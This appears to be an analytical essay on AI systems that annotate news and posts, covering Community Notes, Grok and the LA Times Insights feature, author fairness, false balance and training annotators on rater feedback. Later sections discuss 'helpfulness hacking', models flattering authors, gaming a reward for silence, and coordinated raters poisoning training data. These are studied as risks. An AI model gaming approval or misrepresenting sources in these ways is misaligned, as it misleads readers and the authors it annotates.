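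Benton is probably right about the direction of the effect on unfamiliar subjects, but these studies don't show its size. A direct test would give people the same column with "center left", "center right" or no label, then measure how far each group moved toward the author's view. It could also include a balance rating such as "argues one side", which may do less harm to persuasion because it doesn't name the side, though readers might take it as a criticism of the author. The test would need real readers, because models' estimates of such effects are unreliable. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that AI interventions made people more receptive to news across party lines, but that the models overestimated how well the interventions had worked.

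## What the annotator owes the author and the reader

Even an accurate slant label can drive away some of an author's readers or make the author less persuasive, and the author usually didn't ask for it. An annotator therefore owes authors more than accuracy. It also has separate duties to readers, some of whom asked for the label.

### Five choices

Every host has to decide who can ask for a comment, whether readers see it by default, whether it judges facts or opinions, who approves it, and how the author can answer. X and the Los Angeles Times made very different decisions:

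| | AI notes on X | Grok's verdicts | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the comment | Users who request a note or question the post | A user who tags Grok | The newspaper |
| Who sees it | Everyone who sees the post, once raters approve | People who read the replies | Readers who press a button |
| What it judges | Mostly factual claims | Whatever the user asks about | Slant and opinions |
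| Who approves it | Raters who usually disagree | Nobody | Nobody before publication |
| How the author can answer | Request an additional review | Reply in the thread | Report an error, as any reader can |

The notes on X reach the most people who didn't ask for them, and they also go through the strictest approval. This makes sense because readers who didn't choose to see a comment are less likely to watch for its mistakes. By this standard, Insights was less reckless than its reception suggests, since readers had to press a button to see it. Grok's verdicts are riskier because anyone can read them and nobody approves them first, though the typical one gets only a few dozen views.

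A political label is harder for an author to contest than a factual note. An author who disputes a note about building permits can send the host the city's records, but no similar record can disprove the label "center left." Insights applied such labels and gave columnists no route of their own for contesting them.

A reader's request for a comment shows that somebody wants one, which is a good reason to spend effort on it. But people also question posts in order to mock them, so a request is weak evidence that a post needs correcting, and it doesn't settle what is fair to the author.

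None of the three systems consults the author before publishing. Collaborative Notes comes closest, because contributors can suggest changes to a draft. At launch, though, an author could suggest changes only if some of their own notes had earned helpful status.

### Charity

The principle of charity, an idea from the philosophy of language, is that when a sentence has several possible meanings, an interpreter should prefer the one on which the speaker makes the most sense. Teachers of argument recommend it because refuting a silly version of someone's view doesn't refute the sensible version.

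The reading that "makes the most sense" can be the one that makes the author's statement most accurate or the one that best supports the author's argument, and in the rent-control paragraph these differ. The columnist writes that permits have fallen by 40 percent "since the rent cap came in". If "since" refers only to dates, the sentence is true but gives no reason to oppose the cap. If it also implies that the cap caused the fall, the sentence supports the column's argument, but the 35 percent fall in the neighbouring city makes that implication look weak.

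When a passage can be read in two ways, an annotator can write a comment that is useful on either reading, without telling the public which one the author meant.

The television journalist John Stossel sued Facebook and its fact-checking partner for defamation after the partner labelled his Facebook video about forest fires as missing context. The linked explanation attributed to him the claim that poor management, not climate change, caused the fires. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Defeats John Stossel's Defamation Lawsuit Over Fact-Checks*, Stossel replied that he had never claimed this and that his video repeatedly named climate change as one of the causes. The judge treated the attribution as the reviewer's assessment that Stossel endorsed the views of Michael Shellenberger, a writer who appeared in the video.

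If Stossel described his video correctly, the checker could have avoided the problem by quoting the words it was answering. An AI annotator can easily do this routinely because it has the whole text or transcript. When no sentence contains the claim, the annotator should say that it is addressing an impression the text may leave.

An annotator can also be too charitable. It might summarise the rent-control column as arguing that permits fell faster in this city than next door. That is a better argument than the columnist made, and readers would credit the column with a comparison it doesn't contain. Charity can help an annotator choose between meanings the words can have, but it doesn't justify adding premises.

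### The ideological Turing test

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter standard, the ideological Turing test. A person passes by stating an opponent's position so well that an audience can't tell them from someone who holds it. An annotator would meet the equivalent standard by writing a summary of a column that people who agree with the column would accept as their own view.

A host could run the test by collecting summaries of the same column from the annotator and from people who share the author's position, then showing them unlabelled to others on that side. The annotator passes if these judges pick out its summary no more often than chance. The host should also test counter-views, with the sides reversed, because a counter-view that its supposed supporters don't recognise is as unfair as a bad summary.

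Insights would probably have done well on the first half, since its summary of the column on AI in documentaries was broadly accurate. It would probably have done badly on the second, because people who think documentary-makers should be allowed to use synthetic footage without telling anyone would be very unlikely to offer Val Kilmer's restored voice in *Top Gun: Maverick* as their main argument.

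The test can miss inaccurate summaries when an author disagrees with their own side. Joan C. Williams wanted Democrats to change their tactics without abandoning LGBTQ+ rights. Many Democrats who dislike such advice would accept a summary that exaggerated it, and those who like it might accept one that made it bolder. For a column like hers, the author is a better judge of the summary than any panel of allies.

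The test is also limited to how the annotator describes the argument. People who believe that Los Angeles County stole votes from Spencer Pratt should be able to accept the summary of their case, but they needn't accept the correction below it. An annotator that softened its corrections until every side approved would be misapplying the test.

### Replies and corrections

Professional fact-checkers' rules reflect years of complaints from the people they check. Independent assessors judge applicants to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) against 31 criteria. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* commits members to applying the same standard of evidence to equivalent claims, whoever made them. Members also commit to identifying their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, disclosing interests that might have influenced a source, and setting out relevant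 evidence for a claim as well as the evidence against it.

That last duty is easy to forget in a note of 280 characters. A note that gave only the neighbouring city's figure would violate it, because this city's records support the columnist's number. The rule on interests also applies, so an annotator who cites a landlords' association on how many landlords will sell should mention any campaign by the association against the cap.

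The code also requires fact-checkers to try to contact the person who made a claim and ask for evidence. IFCN limits this duty because contact is often impossible with online claims, and fact-checkers may have safety or other legitimate reasons for not making contact. A slow reply can't hold up the check, and if the speaker adds caveats afterwards, the fact-checker may still examine the original claim.

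AI annotators generally don't show the author a note before it is published, although their hosts are unusually well placed to do so. X can message any of its users, and a newspaper has its columnists' phone numbers. X could send the author a draft note when it goes to raters, without causing any delay. The author might supply a record that the annotator missed, or write "I didn't say that the cap caused this", which the host could show beside the note.

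Some authors would abuse a right of reply. Someone who had spread the rumour about Pratt could use the space to repeat it directly under the correction. X could require a link and put replies to the same vote as notes, which would stop most of this but would also hide some fair replies. A newspaper with a handful of columns a day could have an editor read the replies.

The IFCN expects members to correct mistakes openly and to try to ensure that people who saw the original also see the correction. Removing a bad annotation doesn't meet this standard. The Los Angeles Times took Insights off Gustavo Arellano's column within hours, but that didn't correct the sentence about the Klan for people who had already read it. A short statement of what was wrong, in the same place, would have served both the author and the readers better.

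Authors don't necessarily resent being corrected. De la Fuente and colleagues report that even people who have received Community Notes on their own posts often support the system, which they attribute largely to its openness and explanations. This is encouraging for hosts willing to show authors how a comment was produced.

### What a court would and wouldn't do

An author who can't resolve a complaint with the host has little chance in an American court. Stossel sued Facebook and its fact-checker for defamation over two videos, the one about fires and another, labeled "Partly False," about what he called environmental alarmists. A federal court in California dismissed the case, Stossel v. Meta Platforms, on 11 October 2022.

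Goldman's *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022) recounts that the court held that such labels reflect "a subjective judgment about the accuracy and reliability" of what a video asserts. Such a judgment isn't a statement of objective fact, so it can't be defamatory. The linked articles also helped the defendants because they disclosed the facts behind each label. Loeb & Loeb's *Stossel v. Meta Platforms* (2022) adds that Stossel had not identified any specific false statement about the second video. Meta also won its motion under California's law against suits that target speech on public issues. Goldman, a law professor, expected that ruling to cost Stossel tens of thousands of dollars.

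Another suit involving Meta's fact-checking also failed. PolitiFact reports that a district court dismissed a complaint by the group Children's Health Defense in 2021, and that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024.

Goldman points out that the Stossel ruling may seem strange to non-lawyers, because Facebook called its labels fact checks in public but defended them as opinions in court. He wonders whether a survey would find that people take the labels for facts. If they do, the law protects annotations as opinions even though readers believe they are facts.

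The ruling concerned human reviewers, so it probably doesn't settle the law for machines. The judge protected one person's interpretation of another person's video. It isn't obvious whose interpretation Insights offered, since the newspaper's editors had neither written nor read it. The ruling also doesn't protect an annotator that misstates a plain fact, for example by attributing a quotation to someone who never said it.

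The case has mixed lessons for how much an annotator should explain. Goldman thinks explanations attract lawsuits because they give unhappy authors something specific to attack, and that this risk pushes companies to explain less. But the linked explanations were part of the reason the defendants won, which gives hosts a reason to keep their sources visible. A host that fears the cost of any lawsuit still has a reason to publish bare labels, which are clearly worse for the author.

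### Whether deference protects misleading authors

This courtesy could favour people who mislead carefully. If an annotator corrects the columnist who writes "the cap caused the fall" but not the one who writes "permits have fallen since the cap", writers skilled at insinuation will learn to leave out the word "caused".

The objection works against an annotator that decides whether to comment based on the author's exact words. An annotator should instead decide based on what readers are likely to conclude, and attribute to the author only what the author wrote. It would then give the figures from the two cities under both columns. Under the first, it could add that these figures don't establish the causal claim. Under the second, it wouldn't refer to any claim by the author.

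A columnist who carefully implies a claim instead of stating it still gets a gentler note, which seems right because they said less. Readers get the same evidence either way, which removes most of the benefit of insinuating.

This answer does require the annotator to guess what readers will conclude, and it could guess more suspiciously about one side's columns than the other's. A host can check for this by showing a sentence to a few dozen people from different camps and asking what they take it to mean. If almost nobody reads the permit figure as a claim about causes, the annotator saw a hint that wasn't there.

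Similar reasoning applies to jokes. People often excuse a false claim that has spread by saying "I was only joking," so an annotator can't exempt every text that somebody calls satire. The decision to add a note should depend on whether readers take the joke literally. Nobody will take the columnist's joke literally, so a note on it would be the kind that raters in Li and Bakker's trial often marked as not needed.

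An annotator should defer more strictly to the author on value judgements. If it labels "it is wrong to protect people who already have a lease" as misleading, it takes a side in the dispute while appearing only to check the argument. Deferring here doesn't protect anyone from correction, because there is no error to correct.

### Evidence and verdicts

A reader who scrolls past a post in three seconds would probably prefer a plain "false" to a paragraph of figures, and there is good evidence that plain labels work. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study led by the marketing researcher Cameron Martel in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines, with warning labels on the false ones for half of the participants. Compared with the control group, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly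 28% and willingness to share them by roughly 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels cut sharing by more than 16%.

These are relative reductions. If 50 of every 100 people would have believed a false headline without a label, about 36 would still believe it with one.

But the study put labels on false headlines, so it measured the benefit of correct labels. In the chatbot study by He and colleagues, wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as correctly calling it true raised trust. Readers evidently can't tell a correct verdict from a wrong one by looking at it. The effect of labels on people who distrust fact-checkers is a little troubling for the same reason. That effect is fortunate when the label is correct, but it means that distrusting the labeller only partly protects readers from a wrong one.

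Evidence helps readers catch an annotator's mistakes. A link helps only those who open it, so it is better to put the decisive figure in the note itself and link the source as well. A reader who sees "35% in the neighbouring city" can object, for example, that the neighbouring city is much richer, which they couldn't do if the note just said "misleading".

A note should state a conclusion when the evidence in the note is enough to establish it. Public records refuted the rumour about Pratt's votes, and a note that listed the numbers without adding "so the claim is false" would make hurried readers do needless work. In the rent-control case, the evidence isn't enough to establish a conclusion, so the note should give only the evidence.

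The heading on a note also affects how much the note leaves readers to judge for themselves. Displayed Community Notes have carried the heading "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". De la Fuente and colleagues credit this wording with treating readers as capable of making their own judgments. They don't test the wording separately from the rest of the system, so how much it contributes is uncertain. For a note that an AI system drafted, "Readers approved this context" would be a more accurate heading.

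### Persuasion in conversations and in notes

Conversations with AI systems can shift people's political views, but short notes probably have less effect. In a conversation, an AI system can find out why somebody holds a view and answer that reason, whereas a note gives everyone the same two or three sentences, usually while they are looking at something else. Experiments with conversations are therefore a poor guide to what a counter-view under a column could do, and a weak reason to keep AI systems away from other people's arguments.

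A short comment can do an author a lot of harm, since it usually concerns a specific claim that readers have just read and have no settled opinion about. Martel's warning labels involved no conversation, but they made people clearly less likely to believe a headline.

Hosts also shouldn't rely on disclosure as a safeguard, because an AI system can persuade people who know they are dealing with one. The participants in He and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot, and its wrong verdicts still swayed them. Readers are owed an honest label on AI-generated comments, but the label doesn't make a slanted comment harmless.

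### Comment on request or by default

Commenting on request respects readers' choices and doesn't interrupt those who don't ask. But people mostly ask about claims they already doubt. A reader who finds the permit figure convincing has no reason to press a button or tag Grok, even though the neighbouring city's figure would help that reader most.

Comments shown by default reach that reader, but they also reach everyone else and attach a criticism to the author's work that the author can't remove. The case for them is strongest when a claim is factual, many people have seen it, and an independent check has approved the comment. Opposing views and slant labels meet these conditions poorly. A reader who wants to know what supporters of rent control think can ask, and loses little by not being told unprompted. Opposing views and slant labels therefore seem better left behind a button, as Insights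 had them.

Another kind of default comment isn't about any author. Glauser reports on advertisements that reminded Facebook and Twitter users to consider whether something is accurate before sharing it. In the Facebook study of 33 million users, those who had previously shared misinformation shared 2.6% less of it. In the Twitter study of over 157,000 users, the reduction was up to 6.3%.

These effects look much smaller than the 25% from warning labels, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. In the label study, people in an experiment said what they would share, while the advertisements had to change what people did on a real platform, and the Facebook study followed them for only an hour. A general reminder isn't unfair to any individual author, but readers can't learn about the neighbouring city from it. It would suit posts on which an annotator has doubts but no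 good source.

### When to leave out the other side

A host that requires an opposing view under every column will sometimes make its annotator invent one. This creates false balance, because readers who see two positions side by side reasonably infer that both deserve to be taken seriously.

The clearest cases are factual. Many people evidently believed the rumour about Pratt's votes, but the records contradict it, so listing it as a "different view" under an article on the official count would mislead readers. An annotator can report that the rumour exists and where it came from without presenting it as one side of a debate.

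Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, an assistant handling such questions should give the strongest arguments for each significant position and divide its attention according to the positions' "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they do with the Pratt rumour, and evidence should take priority on questions of fact. But evidence can't settle questions of value, such as whether sitting tenants deserve more protection than newcomers, and there an annotator has good reason to include a view if many thoughtful people hold it.

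Even on questions of values, an annotator doesn't always need to present an opposing view. The same document has the assistant state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong rather than discuss both sides neutrally. Arellano's column against the Ku Klux Klan is in the same category, so it needed no opposing view.

More often, the opposing view is real but answers a different argument. An annotator could check for this by identifying the sentence in the column that each counter-view contradicts. The view that AI lets amateurs picture ancient Rome would fail this check because it contradicts nothing in the documentary producers' column. Some columns would be left with one counter-view or none, which is better than a list of four that leaves readers to work out what the author is supposed to have denied.

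An annotator that declares a debate closed could suppress a dissenting view that later turns out to be right, because its training reflects last year's consensus. It should therefore leave out a factual view only when it has found evidence against that view and can cite the evidence if the author or a reader asks. It should never leave out a view merely because few sources mention it.

If one party's politicians make more false claims in a given month, an annotator that corrects both parties equally often must either ignore some of those claims or look for trivial errors on the other side. IFCN observed in its transparency report for 2020 that political parties in most countries rarely produce the same number of checkable claims. It told its members to choose claims mainly by reach and importance and to avoid false balance, but they still have to explain how their choices are non-partisan.

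### What OpenAI's rules settle

Several other rules in the *Model Spec* apply to annotation nearly unchanged. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users toward its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. A note writer's choice of which posts to correct is a form of emphasis. In the example for the fairness rule, two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof and must get the same score. A columnist could reasonably expect the same consistency from an annotator that labels columns for slant.

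The rule against lying is the most useful one. By default, the assistant must not mislead users, developers or third parties, and misleading includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. An annotator that knew about the neighbouring city and still marked the permit figure "true" without comment would arguably break this rule. In a separate example, the assistant may invent government statistics for a satirical article because nobody expects the truth there, and the same reasoning supports leaving the columnist's joke alone.

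The rules are much less clear about the author. The assistant takes instructions from developers and users, and an annotated author is neither. The ban on misleading third parties protects the author from being deceived, but the author's worry is being misrepresented to others. The ban prevents that only indirectly, because a misrepresentation also deceives the reader. These rules on truth and objectivity don't specify how charitably an assistant should read an absent author, or whether the author should get to reply.

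OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda". That is sensible when a user has asked a question, but an annotator that leaves an opinion column alone hasn't refused anybody. Still, if it annotates columns on housing and always skips those on immigration, it is again open to the complaint about selective emphasis.

The host has a good deal of power over whether an annotator is objective. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but other companies that build on its models have more freedom. In one *Model Spec* example, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant complies, although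 OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. A newspaper could likewise set up an annotator to argue against every column from one side. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of deliberate deception, but it is hard to say whether that includes an undisclosed slant in a list of "different views".

OpenAI explains that the *Model Spec* covers the model, not the whole product. Whether comments appear by default, who approves them and how an author can reply are product decisions. But one reason OpenAI gives for publishing its rules is that people need to understand how and why AI is treating them as it is, so that they can question it. That reason also applies to an author whose argument an AI has labeled as slanted, even if the author never opened the chatbot.

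The rules above come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since revised several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to the premise in the columnist's phrase "at the expense of". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update, on 29 October 2026, with clearer guidance on topics including human intent, oversight and personalisation.

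### Two notes on the rent-control paragraph

Here is a note that an annotator could defend to the columnist and to readers on either side. The figures are as fictional as the column's:

> City records confirm that permits have fallen 40% since the cap began. In the neighbouring city, which has no cap, they fell 35% over the same ten years. These figures alone can't show how much of the fall the cap caused. [Links to both cities' permit records]

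And here is one that it couldn't defend:

> This is misleading. The author blames rent control for a regional slump and ignores that permits fell everywhere. Experts agree that the cap protects vulnerable tenants. There is no evidence that half of landlords will sell, and the average wait for an apartment is 14 months, not several generations.

Most parts of the second note resemble real AI comments, and much of it might be true. It even includes the first note's central point, that permits also fell elsewhere.

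Its first word judges the entire paragraph, when only one sentence has a figure that needs context. "Ignores" is a guess about the author's mind. "Blames" turns a hint into an accusation the author never made, much as Stossel said the fact-checker had done to him. "Everywhere" and "a regional slump" go far beyond a comparison with one other city.

The columnist concedes that the cap protects people who have a lease, and objects to who pays for it. In the sentence about experts, the annotator answers that moral complaint by citing the same protection, and doesn't name any experts. "There is no evidence" is a strong claim to make about a forecast, and an annotator could make it only after a serious search. The annotator also cites the waiting time to correct a joke.

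The first note begins with what the columnist got right, which satisfies the fact-checkers' duty to give the evidence on both sides. It then adds the one fact that most readers would want but don't have, and claims nothing beyond the evidence. It doesn't mention the author or comment on the forecast, the moral judgement or the daughter's waiting lists. If the newspaper wants an opposing view, it can offer one behind a separate button, under a heading that labels it as opinion.

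A supporter of the column could still object that the note understates the cap's effect. Suppose both cities issued 100 permits a year at the start, and the city with the cap now issues 60 while its neighbour issues 65. If the city would also have issued 65 without the cap, then the cap has reduced its permits by 5 out of 65, or about 8%. That is a fair point, but it relies on the two cities being alike in every other way. The note includes both numbers, so readers who accept that assumption can do the calculation themselves.

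An annotator can also test a note by imagining it under a column from the other side. Suppose a defender of the cap writes that permits fell by 35 percent in the neighbouring city, which has no cap, hinting that the cap does no harm. The good note would work there too with its first two sentences reordered, because that column leaves out the 40 percent figure. The annotator would have to rewrite the bad note to blame someone else and cite different experts.

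## Training an annotator on readers' ratings

A developer can instruct an annotator to write like the better of the two rent-control notes, or can train it on notes that raters have liked. X's public ratings make the second method possible. Li and colleagues proposed it in 2025 under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For chatbots, the reward often reflects which of two answers a small group of labellers preferred. Li and colleagues would base it on the whole community of Community Notes raters, and on how those raters disagree. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which measures popularity and not agreement between opponents.)

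### From predicted ratings to a reward

In the proposal, a language model drafts a note and a second model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate it. The system applies the bridging formula to these predictions to estimate the draft's note intercept, which is the reward. Nobody has to read the draft, so a developer could score far more drafts than volunteers could.

Suppose a model drafts two notes on the rent-control columnist's permit figure. The informative note says that permits fell by 35 percent in the neighbouring city, which has no cap. The bland note says that permits depend on many things, including interest rates, land prices and local rules. Half of the simulated raters support the cap and have a viewpoint of −1, and the other half oppose it and have a viewpoint of +1. "Somewhat helpful" counts as half a point:

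| Draft | Supporters of the cap | Opponents of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% helpful, 10% somewhat: 0.95 | 45% helpful, 20% somewhat: 0.55 |
| Bland | 75% helpful, 20% somewhat: 0.85 | 75% helpful, 20% somewhat: 0.85 |

If the overall mean is 0.4 and we again leave out the penalty, the intercept is the average of the two sides minus 0.4:

> informative note: (0.95 + 0.55) ÷ 2 − 0.4 = 0.35
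>
> bland note: (0.85 + 0.85) ÷ 2 − 0.4 = 0.45

Only the bland note, not the informative one, clears the usual threshold of 0.40, so training would push the model toward writing bland notes. The reward doesn't measure what a reader learns. Li and colleagues warn that a naive version "would quickly find a safe, bland optimum".

The reward also has the bridging formula's blind spots. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that the number of viewpoint scales determines how many kinds of disagreement the formula can detect. X uses only one scale to avoid fitting noise, and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, the reward would miss any dispute that cuts across the usual political camps.

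### Supernotes

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had already built a reward of this kind in *Supernotes*, but they used it to choose between drafts rather than to train the writer. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts that combined notes people had already proposed. A neural network, developed with 2.1 million real ratings, then predicted how each member of a simulated jury would rate a draft, given that person's viewpoint and how generously they tended to rate. The network produced a probability for each of the three possible ratings, and the system drew one at random according to those probabilities. Always taking the most likely rating would have inflated the scores by picking "helpful" too often.

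On real posts with several proposed notes, the simulated jury picked the note with the highest actual score 70% of the time. When there were more than three notes to choose from, it did so only 49% of the time.

In the main experiment, 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. A follow-up with 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen drafts from the same system. The Supernote won 61.5% of the time. When both drafts drew on the same human notes, it won 59.1% of the time, which could be close to chance. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a language model combine several people's research, and less from the simulated jury.

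All the Supernotes had predicted scores above 0.40, but their measured scores averaged 0.32. The difference may be due to how few ratings each Supernote got, about five, since X's algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. A more serious problem is that the system checked whether links worked, but not whether the linked pages supported the note. De and colleagues leave that check for future work.

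### What X has built and what it has published

X has since put several models trained on Community Notes data to work in its Community Writer. Miller and colleagues describe them, and SpaceXAI has published much of the material:

| Model | What it does | What X has published |
|---|---|---|
| CN Grok | Researches posts and writes notes | Prompt and a short description of the training |
| ClaimOpinion | Predicts whether raters will find that a note addresses the claim without adding opinion | Training code |
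| Helpfulness Rejector | Predicts whether a draft will reach helpful status | Prompt and a short description of the training |
| Notable Post Model | Predicts which posts will get a helpful note | Training code |
| Deletion Model | Predicts from early ratings whether a note will fail | Training code |

CN Grok is the closest to what Li and colleagues proposed, and X has disclosed the least about it. Miller and colleagues don't say whether its training was reinforcement learning, how it weighed raters' viewpoints, or whether anything checked the notes against their sources. CN Grok's prompt is brief because training has shaped its behaviour. Nobody can read the habits a model learned in training and object to one of them, as anyone can with the detailed instructions that Grok 4.20 follows.

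It is also unclear how much the training helped, because Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer as a whole, including its filters and early deletions. X has the data for a better test. When both models produced an acceptable note, the system submitted CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing those pairs would help show what training on ratings adds to good instructions.

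### Wrong notes that win votes

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking". A model trained to win approval will be accurate when that wins votes, but may otherwise try to win them by other means. They expect the risk to grow because more capable models could assemble impressive evidence for nearly any claim.

How serious this is depends on how closely ratings follow accuracy. Final outcomes follow it fairly well. In Wack and Warren's data, 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false had a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. *Needs More Ratings* also cites research in which early notes agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than not. Individual ratings follow accuracy much less closely. Raters marked notes "helpful" 54.7% of the time on posts Grok judged false and 47.8% of the time on posts it judged true. Some of the notes on true posts were fair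 criticisms of framing, so the real difference may be larger. Still, a seven-point gap gives a reward model trained on individual ratings little information about accuracy.

Raters also seem to respond to more than evidence. In the Collaborative Notes data, De and colleagues found that adopting a suggestion with a link or another verifiable detail didn't predict a larger gain in score. In Li and Bakker's trial, dissatisfied raters called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%), but called them incorrect about as often (24.0% against 22.6%).

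Selecting for approval can turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose that 2% of a model's drafts contain an error that raters like and don't notice. A system that submits its first draft makes this error in 2% of its notes. If it instead writes 100 independent drafts and submits the one with the highest predicted rating, the chance that at least one draft contains the error is:

> 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

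The system will submit that draft whenever it outscores the rest. Reinforcement learning could go further and make such drafts more frequent.

Wu and colleagues found that raters had approved badly sourced health notes. It is still a prediction that a model will learn to exploit such approval, or that someone will deliberately sabotage the training data. Wack and colleagues cite simulations in which coordinated raters, making up 5 to 20% of all raters, could suppress every helpful note on content they chose to protect. A model trained on those ratings would learn that such notes fail, and might stop writing them even after the attackers had left.

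### Notes that all sound the same

Li and colleagues also worry that AI writers will converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style. X's filters already encourage this style, since ClaimOpinion screens new AI writers and Collaborative Notes rejects drafts in an unusual style.

Li and Bakker's AI writer, which used ClaimOpinion as a filter, had a recognisable style. Its notes averaged 36 words, compared with 27 for human notes, and read at about a tenth-grade level, compared with seventh. But this difference between one AI writer and people doesn't show that AI notes are becoming more alike, which for now is a prediction.

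Evidence from other kinds of writing makes it plausible that an annotator trained on readers' ratings could make writing more uniform. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He on argumentative essays. People who wrote with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, produced essays that varied less in both words and content. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a milder effect among programmers in online data-science contests. The wording of their code became more alike, but he found no evidence that their approaches to the problems did.

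Similar wording in annotations is mostly harmless, and might even be fairer to authors because everyone gets the same tone. Similar content is worse, because if every AI writer consults the same few outlets, they will all miss the neighbouring city's records. Li and colleagues suggest a reward for novelty in style, framing or research. A model could earn the style reward just by using odd phrasing, so it would be safer to reward only relevant facts and sources that the other notes on a post lack.

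### Subjects that training would avoid

Notes on claims that are hard to check get few ratings. In Wack and colleagues' study of vaccine posts, 9.3% of the posts that people thought easiest to check got a helpful note, compared with 5.0% of the hardest. The rate was lowest, at 4.6%, for claims that were both hard to check and believable. Contributors proposed just as many notes on the hard claims, but raters mostly skipped those notes rather than voting them down.

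A reward based on whether notes reached helpful status would train a model to neglect these claims. The version Li and colleagues propose might do this less, because a simulated jury can rate every draft, however tedious the subject. But it doesn't help when raters are deadlocked. A good reward model would correctly predict a low score for an accurate note on Spencer Pratt's missing votes.

If the writer predicts a low score, it will probably write something bland if it has to write, but it will skip the post if it can decline without a penalty. CN Grok can decline, though Miller and colleagues don't explain how its training scored that choice. Filters and quotas already cause AI writers to avoid some posts, and Indicator wrote in May 2026 that their topics and languages "reflect the bias of their algorithmic setup". It isn't known whether training on ratings has made this avoidance worse.

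### No signal from the author

X's system doesn't ask authors whether a note reflects what they meant, so a model trained on its data gets no feedback from them.

Raters protect authors to some extent, because they can mark a note as unnecessary and an author's political allies will often vote against an unfair one. But an author whom both camps dislike has no allies among the raters. If a company executive defends a price rise, a note that misrepresents the argument could please raters on both the left and the right, and a model trained on their votes would learn that such notes get good ratings. The bridging formula does nothing to prevent this, though nobody has shown it happening.

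### Checking accuracy against sources

Wu and colleagues' tests of health notes could also serve as a reward. The tests check, in order, whether a note's sources are relevant, whether the note represents them faithfully, and whether it helps the reader. Of the notes that raters had found helpful and that passed the first two tests, 97% also passed the third. Almost all the failures therefore came in the first two, which are hard for raters to carry out while scrolling. A reward that required a note to pass both of those tests would give nothing to a fluent note with an irrelevant link.

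An annotating model could exploit such a reward by accurately repeating a one-sided source. The note "City records confirm that permits have fallen 40% since the cap began" would pass, although it leaves out the neighbouring city. The check should therefore include a search for evidence that the note omits. The annotating model could also learn which errors the judging model overlooks, especially if both are versions of the same model.

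*GitSearch* (2026) uses a check that takes fewer resources, in which a language model scores how consistent an AI note's facts are with a human note that raters found helpful. Using this score as a reward would pass on the human note's mistakes to the annotator. The check also can't be used on the many posts that have no helpful note.

### Rewarding justified silence

Needless notes have a simple remedy in principle. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct note that readers need, loses *c* points for a needless one, and gets nothing for silence. If *p* is the probability that readers need the note, writing is worthwhile only when:

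> *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

The model should write a note only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3. Li and Bakker's writer declined 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It still wrote too many needless notes, so a higher threshold would probably have helped.

*Better with Experience* (2026) describes an AI agent for health notes. At each step, the agent can search, open a source, write the note or abstain from writing one. It also keeps memories of earlier corrections, which help it decide when to stop searching but never count as evidence.

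A model can exploit a reward for silence by staying silent whenever a subject is hard. The reward also depends on knowing when silence was right, which later votes can't reliably show. No note on the Pratt rumour reached helpful status, so a system that relied on votes would count silence as correct on all 29 posts. Specialists would have to label a set of posts for training, including divisive ones that clearly need a note.

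### Asking the author about the summary

Before showing authors any criticism, a host could show them the annotator's summary of their argument and ask whether it is accurate. Training on their answers would directly penalise misreadings, such as the claim that the rent-control columnist blamed the cap for the whole decline. A newspaper could easily collect these answers from its own columnists.

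The most obvious way for the model to exploit this training is to flatter the author. The columnist might accept a summary that credits the column with a comparison it never made. Authors could also reject accurate summaries to avoid an unwelcome correction. Requiring the model to match each point in its summary to a sentence in the text would limit both problems, because a flattering addition would have no matching sentence, and an author would have to explain what was wrong with a point they had plainly written.

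### Written principles

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to comment on other people's fiction without using ratings or examples of good feedback. The reward came from three written criteria: whether the feedback put the important problems first, was specific, and told the writer what to do. The trained models gave more constructive feedback than the comparison models and were especially good at finding subtle problems in human-written stories.

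An annotator's principles would be different, such as quoting the sentence it answers and not guessing at motives. These would correct faults that raters of both camps tolerate. But a model can follow a rule and still miss its purpose. For example, a note that answers a joke with the average waiting time for an apartment is specific, neutral and well sourced, but it treats the joke as a factual claim.

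Principles also add little if the model already follows them. Supernotes' filters rejected fewer than 2% of drafts for being argumentative or unclear, probably because the prompt already asked for neutral, clear writing. They rejected 8% for invalid links, which ordinary software can detect.

### Combining the rewards

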